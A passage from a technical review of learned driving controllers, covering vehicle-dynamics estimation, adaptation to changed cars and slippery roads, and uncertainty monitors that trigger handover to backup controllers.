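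Both can be true because, in the bicycle model, sideways acceleration depends on tyre force divided by mass, and the change in the rate of turn depends on tyre force divided by yaw inertia. In the basic version, where tyre force is proportional to stiffness, doubling the mass, the yaw inertia and the front and rear tyre stiffnesses does not change the vehicle's path. No amount of cornering data can then distinguish the two vehicles, just as acceleration and braking alone could not distinguish a heavy car from one with a weak engine and weak brakes.

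Mass has even less influence on forward motion in this model. Wang and colleagues set the driving force equal to the command times the mass times a fixed maximum acceleration, so the mass cancels out of the acceleration. The physical part of the model therefore predicts the same response to the pedals for a loaded truck and an empty one, and the neural correction has to learn the difference. The seven parameters also leave out tyre friction. A safety filter could not simply take the stopping distance from these estimates, even where they predict normal driving well.

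A camera-only car could run much the same estimator, because the estimator uses motion measurements and commands rather than images. Ordinary cars provide most of those measurements, although sideways speed usually has to be estimated. The world model would be harder to transfer. On an overhead map, turning the vehicle rotates everything by the same angle, and the simulator draws the traffic without perception errors. In a camera image, how far an object shifts when the vehicle moves forward also depends on the object's distance, which a camera-only network has to infer.

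## Simulator experiments in which the same vehicle changes

A car can also change after a policy has learned to drive it. Luggage adds mass, brake pads wear, hitting a kerb can make the steering pull to one side, and rain reduces the tyres' grip. Oh and Park give their network the manufacturer's specifications for the vehicle, but these do not include such later changes. The policy has to tolerate them or infer them from how the car moves.

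### Tolerating a change or inferring it

Domain randomization, in its simplest form, trains a policy in many simulated versions of the car without indicating which version it is driving, so the policy has to learn one way of driving that works for all of them. Adaptation from recent history adds a network that compresses the latest movements and commands into a few numbers for the policy, which need not have a physical meaning. Explicit estimation instead infers specific physical quantities, such as mass or steering bias.

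In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) compared all three on a simulated four-legged robot without a camera. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, uses history. They first trained a policy with privileged access to 17 properties, including the load, motor strength and friction, which an encoder compressed into eight numbers. A second network learned to predict those numbers from the robot's last half-second of states and actions. As in DAgger, they trained this network on walks in which the policy used the network's own imperfect predictions.

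| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 62.4 |
| Explicit estimation of the properties | 56.5 |
| Adaptation from history | 73.5 |
| Access to the true properties | 76.2 |

The eight numbers only have to lead to the right action, so they don't have to separate properties that affect the robot's motion in the same way. But the test favoured fast adaptation, since the properties changed about once a second. A car's load changes far less often, which gives an estimator much longer to estimate it.

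Kumar and colleagues found the randomized policy very conservative. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a related drawback for simulated racing cars without cameras. Randomizing the mass, inertia and other properties led to longer lap times and larger departures from the track than randomizing friction alone. Giving a policy the car's parameters can avoid much of this loss in performance. When Li and colleagues trained their policy on varied cars and gave it each car's parameters, it learned slightly more slowly but drove the original car about as well as before.

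*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of training to a camera policy. The planner first learns in a simulator without images, where copies of it control all the traffic. The researchers vary the response to throttle and steering between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal and give the planner these factors as input. An image encoder then learns to supply the scene features that the planner needs. A car with worn parts would need another component to estimate the factors. The main comparison uses 88 reconstructed scenes of varying difficulty and does not test a car whose dynamics have changed.

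The correction can also come after the policy chooses an action, as in *TAM* (2026), where a separate module adjusts the motor torques of robots that push objects using vision. The module improved both an ordinary policy and one that adapts from history, but the ordinary policy with the module did best. The history-based policy had trained with stronger randomization and moved more cautiously, rotating its gripper by 250 degrees in total, compared with 334 for the ordinary policy.

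### Training a controller through a model of the car

DIVA, the system in *Beyond Planning*, combines domain randomization with explicit estimation. It uses the cameras, lidar and perception network of TransFuser++. Its planner outputs a route and a target speed, which go to a second network, the control decoder, instead of the PID controller that TransFuser++ uses. The decoder also receives scene features, the car's speed and yaw rate (how fast it turns), and an estimate of how the car's response differs from normal. All of DIVA's driving tests took place in CARLA.

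The decoder outputs nine pairs of commands, 0.25 seconds apart. Each pair has one number for the throttle or brake and one for the steering. Interpolation between them gives a pair every 0.05 seconds. A differentiable model of the car then computes the resulting motion over two seconds. This model, fitted beforehand to the CARLA car, includes its gear changes, tyre forces and the delays in its engine and brakes. The training loss compares the computed position, heading and speed with the expert's, and its gradient passes back through the car model to the decoder.

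DIVA learns mainly from motion, although copying the expert's commands would be simpler. This is because the recordings contain only four commands a second, which can misrepresent brief steering movements, and because different commands can produce the same motion. For example, a stationary car stays still under light or heavy braking. DIVA also trains with a loss on the commands, and this loss matters most when the car is stationary.

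A version that learned to copy the commands reproduced the expert's steering more accurately than DIVA, with an average error of 0.009 versus 0.015. But it scored lower on 52 difficult routes, at 62.0 versus 69.3. The training loss may not explain the whole difference, because the copying version also trained without varied cars or examples of recovering from a wrong speed.

Half of DIVA's training examples use an altered simulated car. Its mass, steering gain, engine force and brake force vary from about 22 per cent below normal to 28 per cent above, and its steering has an added bias of up to 0.08, on a scale where full steering is 1. The expert's motion remains the target, so the decoder learns commands that make the altered car move like the normal one. The decoder receives a noisy estimate of the alteration in 70 per cent of examples and no estimate in the rest.

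### Why speed and yaw rate do not reveal the mass

During a drive, a disturbance observer supplies the estimate. It measures only speed and yaw rate, which reveal two net errors. The net steering bias is the error b + (k − 1)c described earlier, for a command c, a steering bias b and a steering gain k. The net acceleration error is

D = d + (E/M − 1)·a₁ + (B/M − 1)·a₂ − g sin γ.

Here a₁ is the acceleration the engine would give the normal car, and a₂ is the negative acceleration from its brakes. E, B and M are the engine force, brake force and mass relative to normal, γ is the slope of the road, and d is any other disturbance.

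D alone cannot distinguish these causes. A car that is 20% heavier has the same E/M, 1/1.2, as one whose engine is a sixth weaker, and a climb can lower D by the same amount. Cornering does not distinguish them either, because the model scales yaw inertia and tyre stiffness with mass, so the changes cancel out. A real load may also move the centre of mass, which the engineers do not vary.

The observer is an unscented Kalman filter. Every 0.05 seconds, it uses the model of the normal car and its current estimates to predict the speed and yaw rate. If x is the vector of estimates, y the measurements and ŷ the predictions, the correction is

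x ← x + K(y − ŷ).

The matrix K makes the correction larger when the estimates are uncertain and smaller when the measurements are noisy. "Unscented" means the filter runs a small set of sample states through the car model to calculate these uncertainties. The filter pauses the estimates if the speed changes more than the tyres could cause, because the car has probably hit something.

Worn brakes are harder to detect in time. While the car is cruising, a₂ is zero, so the brakes contribute nothing to D. If they have lost a fifth of their force, braking that should slow the car at 4 m/s² slows it at only 3.2 m/s². From 13 m/s, the car then needs 26 metres to stop instead of 21, unless the controller can brake harder. The observer can respond once braking begins, but the policy cannot use the observer's estimate to slow the car beforehand.

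### DIVA in the unchanged car

The engineers compared four combinations of planner and controller on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a lower value means smoother driving.

| Planner and controller | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with its PID controller | 83.34 | 67.6 | 16.4 |
| DIVA's planner with the same PID controller | 83.80 | 67.1 | 16.7 |
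| TransFuser++ with model predictive control | 79.59 | 61.2 | 10.9 |
| DIVA | 86.73 | 71.7 | 8.9 |

DIVA's planner performed only slightly better than the original when both used the PID controller, so the improvement comes mainly from the control decoder. DIVA succeeded in 90 per cent of the emergency-braking tests, compared with 78 per cent for TransFuser++, but in 40 per cent of the tests where it had to give way, compared with 50 per cent for TransFuser++.

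Model predictive control simulates many possible command sequences, favours those that follow the plan best, applies the first command and then repeats the calculation. This version used DIVA's vehicle model and observer. It probably scored low because it tried to follow the planner's whole route over the next two seconds, and the planner predicts the distant part unreliably.

Most of DIVA's advantage over a version that used the same planner with PID control came from the 52 difficult routes, which the engineers had selected for their demands on steering and speed control. DIVA scored 69.3 on them and the PID version 60.1. On the other 168 routes, the scores were 92.1 and 91.2.

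Withholding the observer's estimate on the difficult routes did not lower the score, which was 70.0 without the estimate and 69.3 with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +5.0. This is unsurprising, because there is little to correct in a normal car. Replacing the fitted model with a rough kinematic one also left the score almost unchanged, at 68.6, but raised the mean jerk from 10.8 to 16.2 m/s³.

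When the decoder also received the car's acceleration, the score fell to 60.3, though the confidence interval for this difference just includes zero. The decoder can largely infer the previous command from the acceleration and may learn to repeat it, which is the copycat problem that Wen and colleagues described.

### Steering bias, delay and other changes to the car

The researchers first tested a changed car on 16 routes with almost all traffic removed. They varied mass, steering gain, engine torque, brake torque and tyre friction, and added a steering bias or a delay before commands took effect. DIVA stayed closest to the lane centre in all 17 conditions, including the unchanged car. They also tested four of these types of change, each at one strength, on the 52 difficult routes with traffic, and DIVA had the highest driving score every time.

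In one test, the car had to turn left at night with a steering bias of 0.10, slightly more than the training maximum. At 20 km/h, this bias turns the front wheels by about 6 degrees when the command is zero. Without correction, the car would follow a circle with a radius of about 27 metres, drifting 4 centimetres from a straight path in 0.25 seconds and 1.3 metres in 1.5 seconds. The observer found the bias within 0.25 seconds, and the controllers that used its estimate stayed in the lane. The ordinary PID controller and DIVA without the estimate left the lane and hit objects beside the road.

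This is the most direct comparison here of domain randomization and estimation in a driving network, because DIVA without the estimate had also trained on varied cars. It is not quite a fair test of randomization, though, because the decoder had received an estimate in most of its training and has no long record of past commands from which to infer the bias. A policy trained entirely without estimates, or one with Rapid Motor Adaptation, might have done better, but the experiments included neither.

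A conventional PID controller that used the observer's estimate followed the path about as well as DIVA under steering faults, but drove less smoothly. Much of the robustness to steering bias therefore comes from the observer.

DIVA, the learned controller, had a clearer advantage when there was a delay (dead time) before commands took effect. It remained stable, although its training had not included any dead time, while the PID controller with the observer drove much less accurately and more jerkily. *Beyond Planning* attributes this to DIVA planning its commands over two seconds. Parts of its training may also have helped, because the vehicle model includes actuator lags and 30 per cent of the examples used delayed perception.

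Model predictive control had the highest driving score in most conditions of the nearly traffic-free test. It can follow a reliable route very well when the car's dynamics change, but it depends more than DIVA on the quality of that route. It also took 45 milliseconds per control cycle on a desktop processor, close to the 50-millisecond limit for sending 20 commands a second. DIVA's complete cycle took 21 milliseconds.

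### Driving between camera images

Perception takes most of DIVA's computing time, about 16 milliseconds per cycle on a powerful desktop graphics card, and would take longer on a weaker computer. DIVA can therefore run its control decoder more often than its perception network. Between perception updates, it keeps the last scene features and shifts the stored route to account for the car's movement. The decoder then computes a new command from this route and the latest speed and yaw rate. Each of these control cycles takes 3.8 milliseconds.

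With this fast loop, the driving score stayed almost unchanged even with only five perception updates a second and a latency of 0.1 seconds. When the same network held each command until the next update, its score fell sharply. The PID controller also stayed close to its normal score when it used the stored route this way, so the method does not depend on a learned controller.

The fast loop can correct the car's motion, but it cannot respond to a pedestrian who appears between two updates. If updates arrive every 0.2 seconds and latency adds another 0.1 seconds, a car at 13 m/s may travel up to 3.9 metres before the pedestrian affects its commands.

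### Updating the policy during use

DIVA's networks stay fixed after training, and only the observer's estimates change. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead keep training the policy of a four-rotor drone while it flies. A small network learns the difference between the measured acceleration and what a simple physical model predicts. The system adds this correction to a simulator, trains the policy there and sends the new version to the drone. The system can adapt to a new disturbance within five seconds of training.

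| Average distance from the hovering target (m) | Small disturbance | Large disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no adaptation | 0.328 | 1.228 |
| DATT, a fixed policy that uses a disturbance estimate | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Policy updated in flight | 0.008 | 0.105 |

Updating the policy was hardly better than giving a fixed policy an estimate when the disturbance was small, but it halved the remaining error when the disturbance was large. Continued training therefore seems most useful for conditions well outside those the policy was trained on before deployment.

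Pan and colleagues report similar improvements for a policy that receives the image positions of seven points instead of the drone's position and speed. In the real flights, however, these positions came from motion-capture data, not from a camera. A car may also have to adapt faster, because at 13 m/s it travels 65 metres in five seconds and may reach the first icy bend before then.

Most related work on cars updates a vehicle model inside a conventional controller. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Levy, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) uses a Kalman filter to adjust a learned model to new terrain. *SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) keeps the mass and dimensions fixed and learns only the errors in the tyre forces, so it needs less data. Both methods could in principle follow a route chosen by a camera network, but neither changes the network's choice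 of route or speed.

### Slippery roads

DIVA's observer did not help when the engineers changed the tyre friction. The tyre equation in its vehicle model shows why. The sideways force is

F = μN·tanh(Cα / (μN)),

where N is the load on the tyre, C its stiffness and α its slip angle, the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the one in which it travels. When α is small, the force is almost exactly Cα, so μ disappears from the equation. A tyre using a fifth of its grip needs a slip angle only about 1 per cent larger than it would with unlimited grip. At half the grip, the difference is 10 per cent, and at nine-tenths it is 64 per cent. By the time friction has a clear effect, the car is close to sliding.

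When the tyres reach their limit under braking, the net acceleration error grows, but weak brakes would have the same effect. Pressing the brake pedal harder may compensate for weak brakes but cannot produce more grip on ice. DIVA still stayed closest to the lane centre in the tests with altered friction, so that advantage must come from something other than the observer.

The car in those tests also started with unusually high grip. In the fitted model, the maximum sideways force is 2.40 times the load on the front tyres and 2.65 times the load on the rear tyres. Both ratios are about three times the value for dry asphalt. During training, the engineers multiplied friction by factors between 0.4 and 1. The lowest factor still leaves a friction coefficient of about 1, so DIVA never trained on a road as slippery as dry asphalt, let alone ice. A coefficient of 0.2 would have required a factor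 of about 0.08.

*SceneFactory* (2026) reports another negative result, even though its friction-aware policy receives weather information directly. On a moderately wet road, this policy reached its destination in 77.9 per cent of cases, compared with 78.0 per cent for a policy trained only on dry roads. The friction coefficient was 1.1 on the dry road and 0.86 on the wet one, so even the wet road offered good grip.

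On the wet road, the peak deceleration needed to avoid a crash averaged 27.8 m/s² for the friction-aware policy and 58.7 m/s² for the other. Both values are several times what a car could achieve on that road, so the averages must include many situations in which braking alone could no longer prevent a collision. *SceneFactory* interprets the lower average as gentler braking, but it is better evidence that the friction-aware policy left more room.

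Training can also prepare a policy for slipping without estimating friction. Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, train a lane-keeping policy on snowy roads in CARLA against an adversary, a second network that tries to make it fail. The car carries out the command

(1 − α)u + αw,

where u is the policy's command, w the adversary's and α here the adversary's share. With α = 0.1, the adversary can reduce a full steering command of 1 to 0.8. This resembles weak steering, which the policy can counter by steering more, but on ice more steering may produce no extra sideways force. The policy also receives its exact speed, distance from the lane centre and heading error, which reduces how much it has to infer from the snowy images.

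A wrong assumption about friction alone can cause a crash. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) tests controllers that don't use cameras on a lap where the friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 1.0. A controller that assumed a constant 0.6 crashed after 262 metres, on a stretch where the true value was 0.3. The lap includes hard acceleration, braking and cornering, which make friction much easier to estimate than in everyday driving.

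A camera can warn of a slippery patch before the tyres reach it. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small image network to assign probabilities to different road surfaces, then averages the surfaces' typical friction coefficients, weighted by those probabilities. The typical error in the estimated coefficient was 0.10. In a simulated drive, using the camera estimate of 0.80 instead of the default 0.51 reduced the number of rounds needed to fit the tyre model from seven to two.

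Wu and colleagues matched the simulated road's friction to its appearance, so their drive could not show what happens when ice looks like wet asphalt. *VLM-CASE* (2026) also gives snowy roads in CARLA both a snow texture and a low friction coefficient. A harder test would keep the images the same and change only the friction.

The averaging also causes trouble when the image is ambiguous. If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to dry asphalt with μ = 0.8 and 0.3 to ice with μ = 0.2, the average is 0.62, which describes neither surface. In the earlier example with 50 metres of clear sight, this value would allow about 22 m/s, but the safe speed on ice is 13 m/s. A cautious controller would have to use the value for ice until it had better evidence that the road was dry.

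## Experiments in which an uncertain network hands over control

A driving network that mistakes ice for wet asphalt in camera images could still be safe if a monitor detected in time that its commands were unreliable and another controller took over. In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) trained networks to output an estimate of their uncertainty with each command, and had a conventional controller take over when that uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They describe the method as robust to both varying dynamics and partial observability, but they tested the two separately, and the test with changed dynamics involved neither a camera nor a car.

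### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, so more data of the right kind would reduce it. For example, a network trained only on empty roads has epistemic uncertainty about a road with a fallen tree on it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from what the sensors cannot measure, such as whether someone is standing behind a parked van, so more data from the same sensors would not reduce it.

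Lee and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's connections at each training step to make the network less likely to memorise its examples. Engineers usually turn dropout off after training, but Lee and colleagues leave it on and run each image through the network several times with different connections missing. The resulting commands should nearly agree if the image is familiar and differ if it is not. This approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

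For aleatoric uncertainty, the network has a second output, the variance σ². If y is the expert's command and μ the network's, the loss for one example is

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ².

A large σ² reduces the penalty for an error, but it also increases the logarithmic term, which raises the loss where errors are small. For a given error, the loss is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. Over many examples with the same image, the best μ is the average of the expert's commands and the best σ² is their variance. The total uncertainty is the variance of μ over the repeated passes plus the average of σ².

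In the earlier braking example, where identical images conceal a hazard with probability p, the network learns μ = p and σ² = p(1 − p). For p = 0.1, it brakes with a strength of only 0.1, but its variance of 0.09 shows that the expert's commands varied. The learned variance can therefore signal that a van might be hiding someone. But it is the same for every identical-looking van, so a threshold below 0.09 would trigger a handover at all of them.

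### The search for a threshold

Lee and colleagues find the threshold with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure suited to rare events. Each round draws candidate thresholds from a normal distribution and tests each in a simulated run. The network is in control until a disturbance occurs, such as a new object in the image. From then on, the expert takes over as soon as the uncertainty exceeds the candidate threshold. The method ranks the candidates by reward, fits a new normal distribution to the best ones and repeats.

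A successful run earns a reward of T, the number of time steps allowed for the task, and each step under the network's control earns 1. If only success were rewarded, the search would settle on a threshold of zero, because the expert usually performs better than the network. The per-step reward shifts the search towards the highest threshold at which the expert can still take over and complete the task.

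These rewards penalize failure only lightly. Raising the threshold increases the average reward if it lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points but keeps the network in control for an extra 3 per cent of the time. That would be a bad trade-off if failure meant a crash. The thresholds found by the search lay close to the boundary between success and failure, so a faster car or a nearer obstacle might require a lower one. The search also needs examples of the disturbance, so the threshold is tuned to a type of disturbance that the network has never trained on.

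### What the 2018 experiments changed

The expert in all the experiments was a model predictive controller with access to the full state. It planned with differential dynamic programming, which repeatedly improves a sequence of commands using a dynamics model.

| Task | Input to the network | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Position, angle and both speeds | Cart mass changed from 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
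| Balancing a pole on a cart | Greyscale images | New object in the image |
| Steering a simulated one-fifth-scale car at 5 m/s | Colour images from one camera | New obstacle in view |

In each task, the search found thresholds that let the expert take over in time. The first task changed the dynamics but hid only the mass. In the other two, the network had no direct measurements of speed, but the new objects were in plain view. Those two tests therefore measured the response to unfamiliar objects and provide no evidence about hidden ones, such as a pedestrian behind a van. No test changed the dynamics of a camera-driven car.

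In the image-based cart task, larger objects caused more uncertainty. With colour images, the uncertainty was also extremely sensitive to the object's colour, so Lee and colleagues switched to greyscale. A bright but harmless object might therefore cause a handover when a dull and dangerous one does not. In the car simulator, they found that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal", and they suggested networks that predict how uncertainty will develop.

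### Why one image gives no early warning of ice

The cart network received positions and speeds, but not the mass or its own past commands. A change in mass therefore did not immediately change the network's input or its uncertainty. The uncertainty could rise only after the lighter cart had moved into a state that was rare in training.

A driving network that receives one image at a time has the same problem. If an icy bend looks exactly like a wet one, the network's uncertainty is the same on both. Suppose the car enters a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 13 m/s. Following the bend takes a sideways acceleration of 3.4 m/s², but at μ = 0.2 the tyres can provide only about 2.0 m/s². With this shortfall of 1.4 m/s², the car is half a metre off its path after about 0.8 seconds. If its side started 0.85 metres from the edge of the lane, the car leaves the lane 0.3 seconds later.

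The view from half a metre off the path may be familiar to a network trained on shifted images, as PilotNet was. To such a network, the start of a skid looks like an ordinary steering error. The network may then steer further into the bend without any rise in uncertainty, although the tyres are already at the limit of their grip.

The learned variance could provide an earlier warning, but only if the training data included wet and icy roads that look alike and an expert who knows the friction and drives differently on each. The network would then learn a high variance for such images. Lee and colleagues' car data included no such variation.

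A monitor with access to recent motion, such as DIVA's disturbance observer, could detect that the car is turning less than its steering angle implies. On ice, however, this happens only near the limit of grip, so this alarm would also come only once the car is in the bend.

### Ensembles and early failure prediction

*Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used other networks as the backup instead of an expert. Three networks could steer a real one-fifth-scale car around an oval track. One received position, heading and speeds from GPS, and the other two each received images from one camera. The camera networks used the same dropout design as the group's 2019 paper on early failure detection.

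At each step, the network with the lowest total variance steered the car. The researchers chose this rule over a weighted average because, if one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands would send the car straight into it.

They then corrupted the sensor data with false positions outside the track and grey bars across the images. Driving alone, each network crashed quickly in all ten of its trials. The ensemble completed 51 laps without a failure, some of them with added noise. Corrupting the GPS data reduced the GPS network's share of the steering from 73 to 23 per cent. Corrupting the left camera's images reduced the left-camera network's share only from 14 to 10 per cent, because its uncertainty only doubled.

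The experiments did not vary the car's dynamics. On a slippery track, this selection rule might make matters worse. The GPS network's input would include unusual sideways motion, which could raise its variance, while the camera images still looked normal. The rule would then give the steering to a camera network because its input showed no sign of the skid.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) tests whether dropout uncertainty can predict crashes of a simulated car at about 15 miles per hour. It measures performance by the AUC, the probability that an unsafe case receives a higher score than a safe one. For a network that output a single steering angle, the variance had an AUC of only 0.64 in detecting unsafe steering, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

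They had more success with a network that chose among 200 ranges of steering angle. Its mutual information, a measure of how much the outputs of the repeated passes differ, had an AUC of 0.77. Mutual information is 1 bit if half the passes give left a probability of 1 and the other half give right a probability of 1, but it is zero if every pass gives left and right equal probability. Three seconds before a crash, this measure detected 73 per cent of cases and raised a false alarm in 28 per cent of normal ones. A car that checked every three seconds would have more than 300 false alarms in an hour of normal driving.

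*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) uses such measures to trigger graded responses. The car slows when mutual information is high. If fewer than 70 per cent of the sampled networks agree with the chosen steering, the car slows and alerts the operator. Below 60 per cent, it brakes to a stop and asks the operator to take over. In an unfamiliar scene with a stationary vehicle ahead, these responses raised the estimated probability of staying safe from 0.00 to 0.90. In the familiar scene, the car never stopped unnecessarily. The researchers chose the thresholds after observing how uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle in earlier runs.

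*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares dropout with deep ensembles, which are copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. Disagreement between the copies indicates uncertainty. The paper also tests two older monitors. SelfOracle compresses and reconstructs each camera image and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. ThirdEye uses maps of which parts of the image influenced the driving network.

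The simulated car had to keep its lane at 30 miles per hour. Its 265 failures came from unfamiliar weather and light, or from faults deliberately introduced into the network. The table shows averages over the three groups of tests:

| Monitor | Missed 1 s before failure (%) | Alarms that were false, 1 s (%) | Missed 3 s before failure (%) | Alarms that were false, 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 2 | 61 | 17 | 66 |
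| Ensemble of 5 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 29 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| SelfOracle | 6 | 33 | 36 | 47 |
| ThirdEye | 7 | 75 | 18 | 76 |

The ensemble of five was also faster than dropout, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6. The share of false alarms depends on how much normal driving the test contains, so it would differ on a real road.

SelfOracle did worst when the weather was normal and the fault lay in the network. It missed 59 per cent of those failures when predicting three seconds ahead, because little in the images was unusual. Ice that looks like wet asphalt presents the same problem. An ensemble would probably not solve it, since all its networks receive the same ordinary-looking image and may output the same unsuitable command.

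### Monitors for current driving networks

Recent monitors are usually small networks trained to predict the failures of a larger driving network, which is left unchanged. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, which predicts whether a planned path will overlap with another road user. It uses the planner's internal features and the predicted paths of nearby vehicles relative to the plan. In tests with four planners on nuScenes recordings, it could detect half of the colliding plans, but at that detection rate 37 to 54 per cent of its alarms were false.

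In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations, only 5 per cent of the alarms were false at the same detection rate, but half of the samples led to a collision. Those figures imply false alarms in about 2.7 per cent of safe samples. If only one sample in 1,000 led to a collision, as might happen in calmer traffic, about 98 per cent of the alarms would be false at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

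Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, read warning signs from three camera-based driving networks on Bench2Drive. SRP gives a risk score to each internal element that represents a road user, part of the road or the car's own plan, then combines the scores so that a few high ones can trigger an alarm. A simpler monitor for comparison, temporal consistency, measures how much recent plans and commands have changed. The results below use thresholds fixed before the test:

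| Driving network | Monitor | Failures missed (%) | Safe frames with a false alarm (%) | Average warning, detected failures (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 56 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 40 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| UniAD | SRP | 24 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 44 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| VAD | SRP | 19 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 30 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

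A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means the alarm is on for about three minutes in each hour of safe driving. When Liang and colleagues instead chose the thresholds on the test routes, SRP missed about as many DriveTransformer failures as temporal consistency did and had a longer average warning time. Choosing thresholds this way can therefore make results too favourable.

Alarms raised more than two seconds before a failure counted as false, which penalizes monitors that warn earlier. In one published example, the car lost control and then hit a stationary object. The risk score fluctuated before staying high, but Liang and colleagues give no separate detection rate for routes with this kind of loss of control.

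A monitor may not need access to a network's internal features to predict large planning errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors that predict when VAD's planned path will be an average of more than two metres from the human driver's. A monitor using internal features had an AUC of 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path had an AUC of 0.924. Adding the internal features to the second monitor brought no clear improvement.

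This monitor could have an unfair advantage because the planned path helps determine the error it predicts. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other failures, such as contact with the road boundary, and again found no clear benefit from internal features. Changes to the vehicle should appear first in measurements of its motion, but the recordings contained no deliberate changes.

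Some monitors check properties that may not change when the dynamics do. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a driving network's planned path matches its written description of the manoeuvre. The two can match even if both are suitable only for a dry road. *OGAM* (2026) monitors whether robot policies attend to the object named in their instructions. It detected 87 to 100 per cent of failures and stopped 3 to 5 per cent of successful runs. In most of the failures it missed, the policy attended to the right object but the movement went wrong.

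### Limits on the number of missed alarms

Formal guarantees are still rare in this field. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most published systems offer better test results instead. Michelmore and colleagues' 2019 guarantee concerns the accuracy of such a test result. To estimate the probability of safe driving to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of missing that range, they need more than

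ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

simulated runs. For θ = γ = 0.05, that is 738 runs. The estimate applies only to the conditions simulated. On a roundabout, their dropout network had an estimated safety of 0.87 without rain and 0.58 once they included it.

Conformal methods set an alarm threshold with a proven limit on missed failures. Suppose engineers record a risk score two seconds before each of 50 failures and set the threshold at the second-lowest score. If the next failure arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51 scores. The monitor misses the failure only if its score is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9 per cent. With 50 recorded failures, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2 per cent, unless the alarm is always on.

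*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the idea to aircraft. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and compares it with states from unsafe runs. In a test with ten calibration sets of 50 unsafe runs each and 500 test runs, the miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit. This kind of guarantee does not limit false alarms, and it requires future failures to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so failures recorded on wet asphalt cannot guarantee a miss rate on ice.

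### What the backup controller has to know

Handing over control helps only if the backup can handle the situation. Lee and colleagues' expert had access to the full state in every task, and in the driving task its dynamics model adapted to data. To steer around the new obstacle, the expert also needed the obstacle's position. If such a controller were always available in a real car, it could drive the whole way. Lee and colleagues justify using the network by citing the computing power and energy the expert needs, or a human expert's limited endurance.

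A backup that relies on the same cameras as the network cannot see a pedestrian behind a van any better than the network can, so it can only drive more cautiously. It may also make its own errors about the vehicle, as the design of *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. ARGUS checks each plan for predicted collisions, missed stop signals and dangerous stalling. After repeated warnings, a rule-based controller takes over, finds a path around obstacles and sets the speed. The network regains control after a run of plans with no predicted hazard.

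In CARLA tests with three driving networks, ARGUS prevented 64 per cent of violations. But it predicts the car's motion over the next three seconds with a simple bicycle model that omits mass, friction and delay, so on an icy bend it could approve a path that the tyres cannot follow. ARGUS enlarges the predicted outline of the car by up to 30 per cent to allow for errors, but a skidding car soon leaves the enlarged outline. Its speed rule also uses a fixed value for comfortable braking. If that value were 3 m/s², it would exceed the 2 m/s² of deceleration available at μ = 0.2.

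The simplest backup brakes to a standstill. When Xiong and colleagues connected RiskMonitor's alarm to the brakes, UniAD's collision rate in the NeuroNCAP simulator fell from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. NeuroNCAP moves the car with a kinematic model, which leaves out tyre forces, so the result does not show how the method would work on ice.

Braking requires little knowledge of the scene, but the warning must come early enough. At 13 m/s, with 0.5 seconds before the brakes act, the car needs 17 metres to stop on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and 50 metres on ice (μ = 0.2). The warning must come at least 1.3 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle on the dry road, and 3.8 seconds before on ice. SRP's average warnings of 1.4 to 1.7 seconds would just be enough on the dry road. On ice, after a warning of 1.5 seconds, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. A human backup would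 need additional time to take the wheel.

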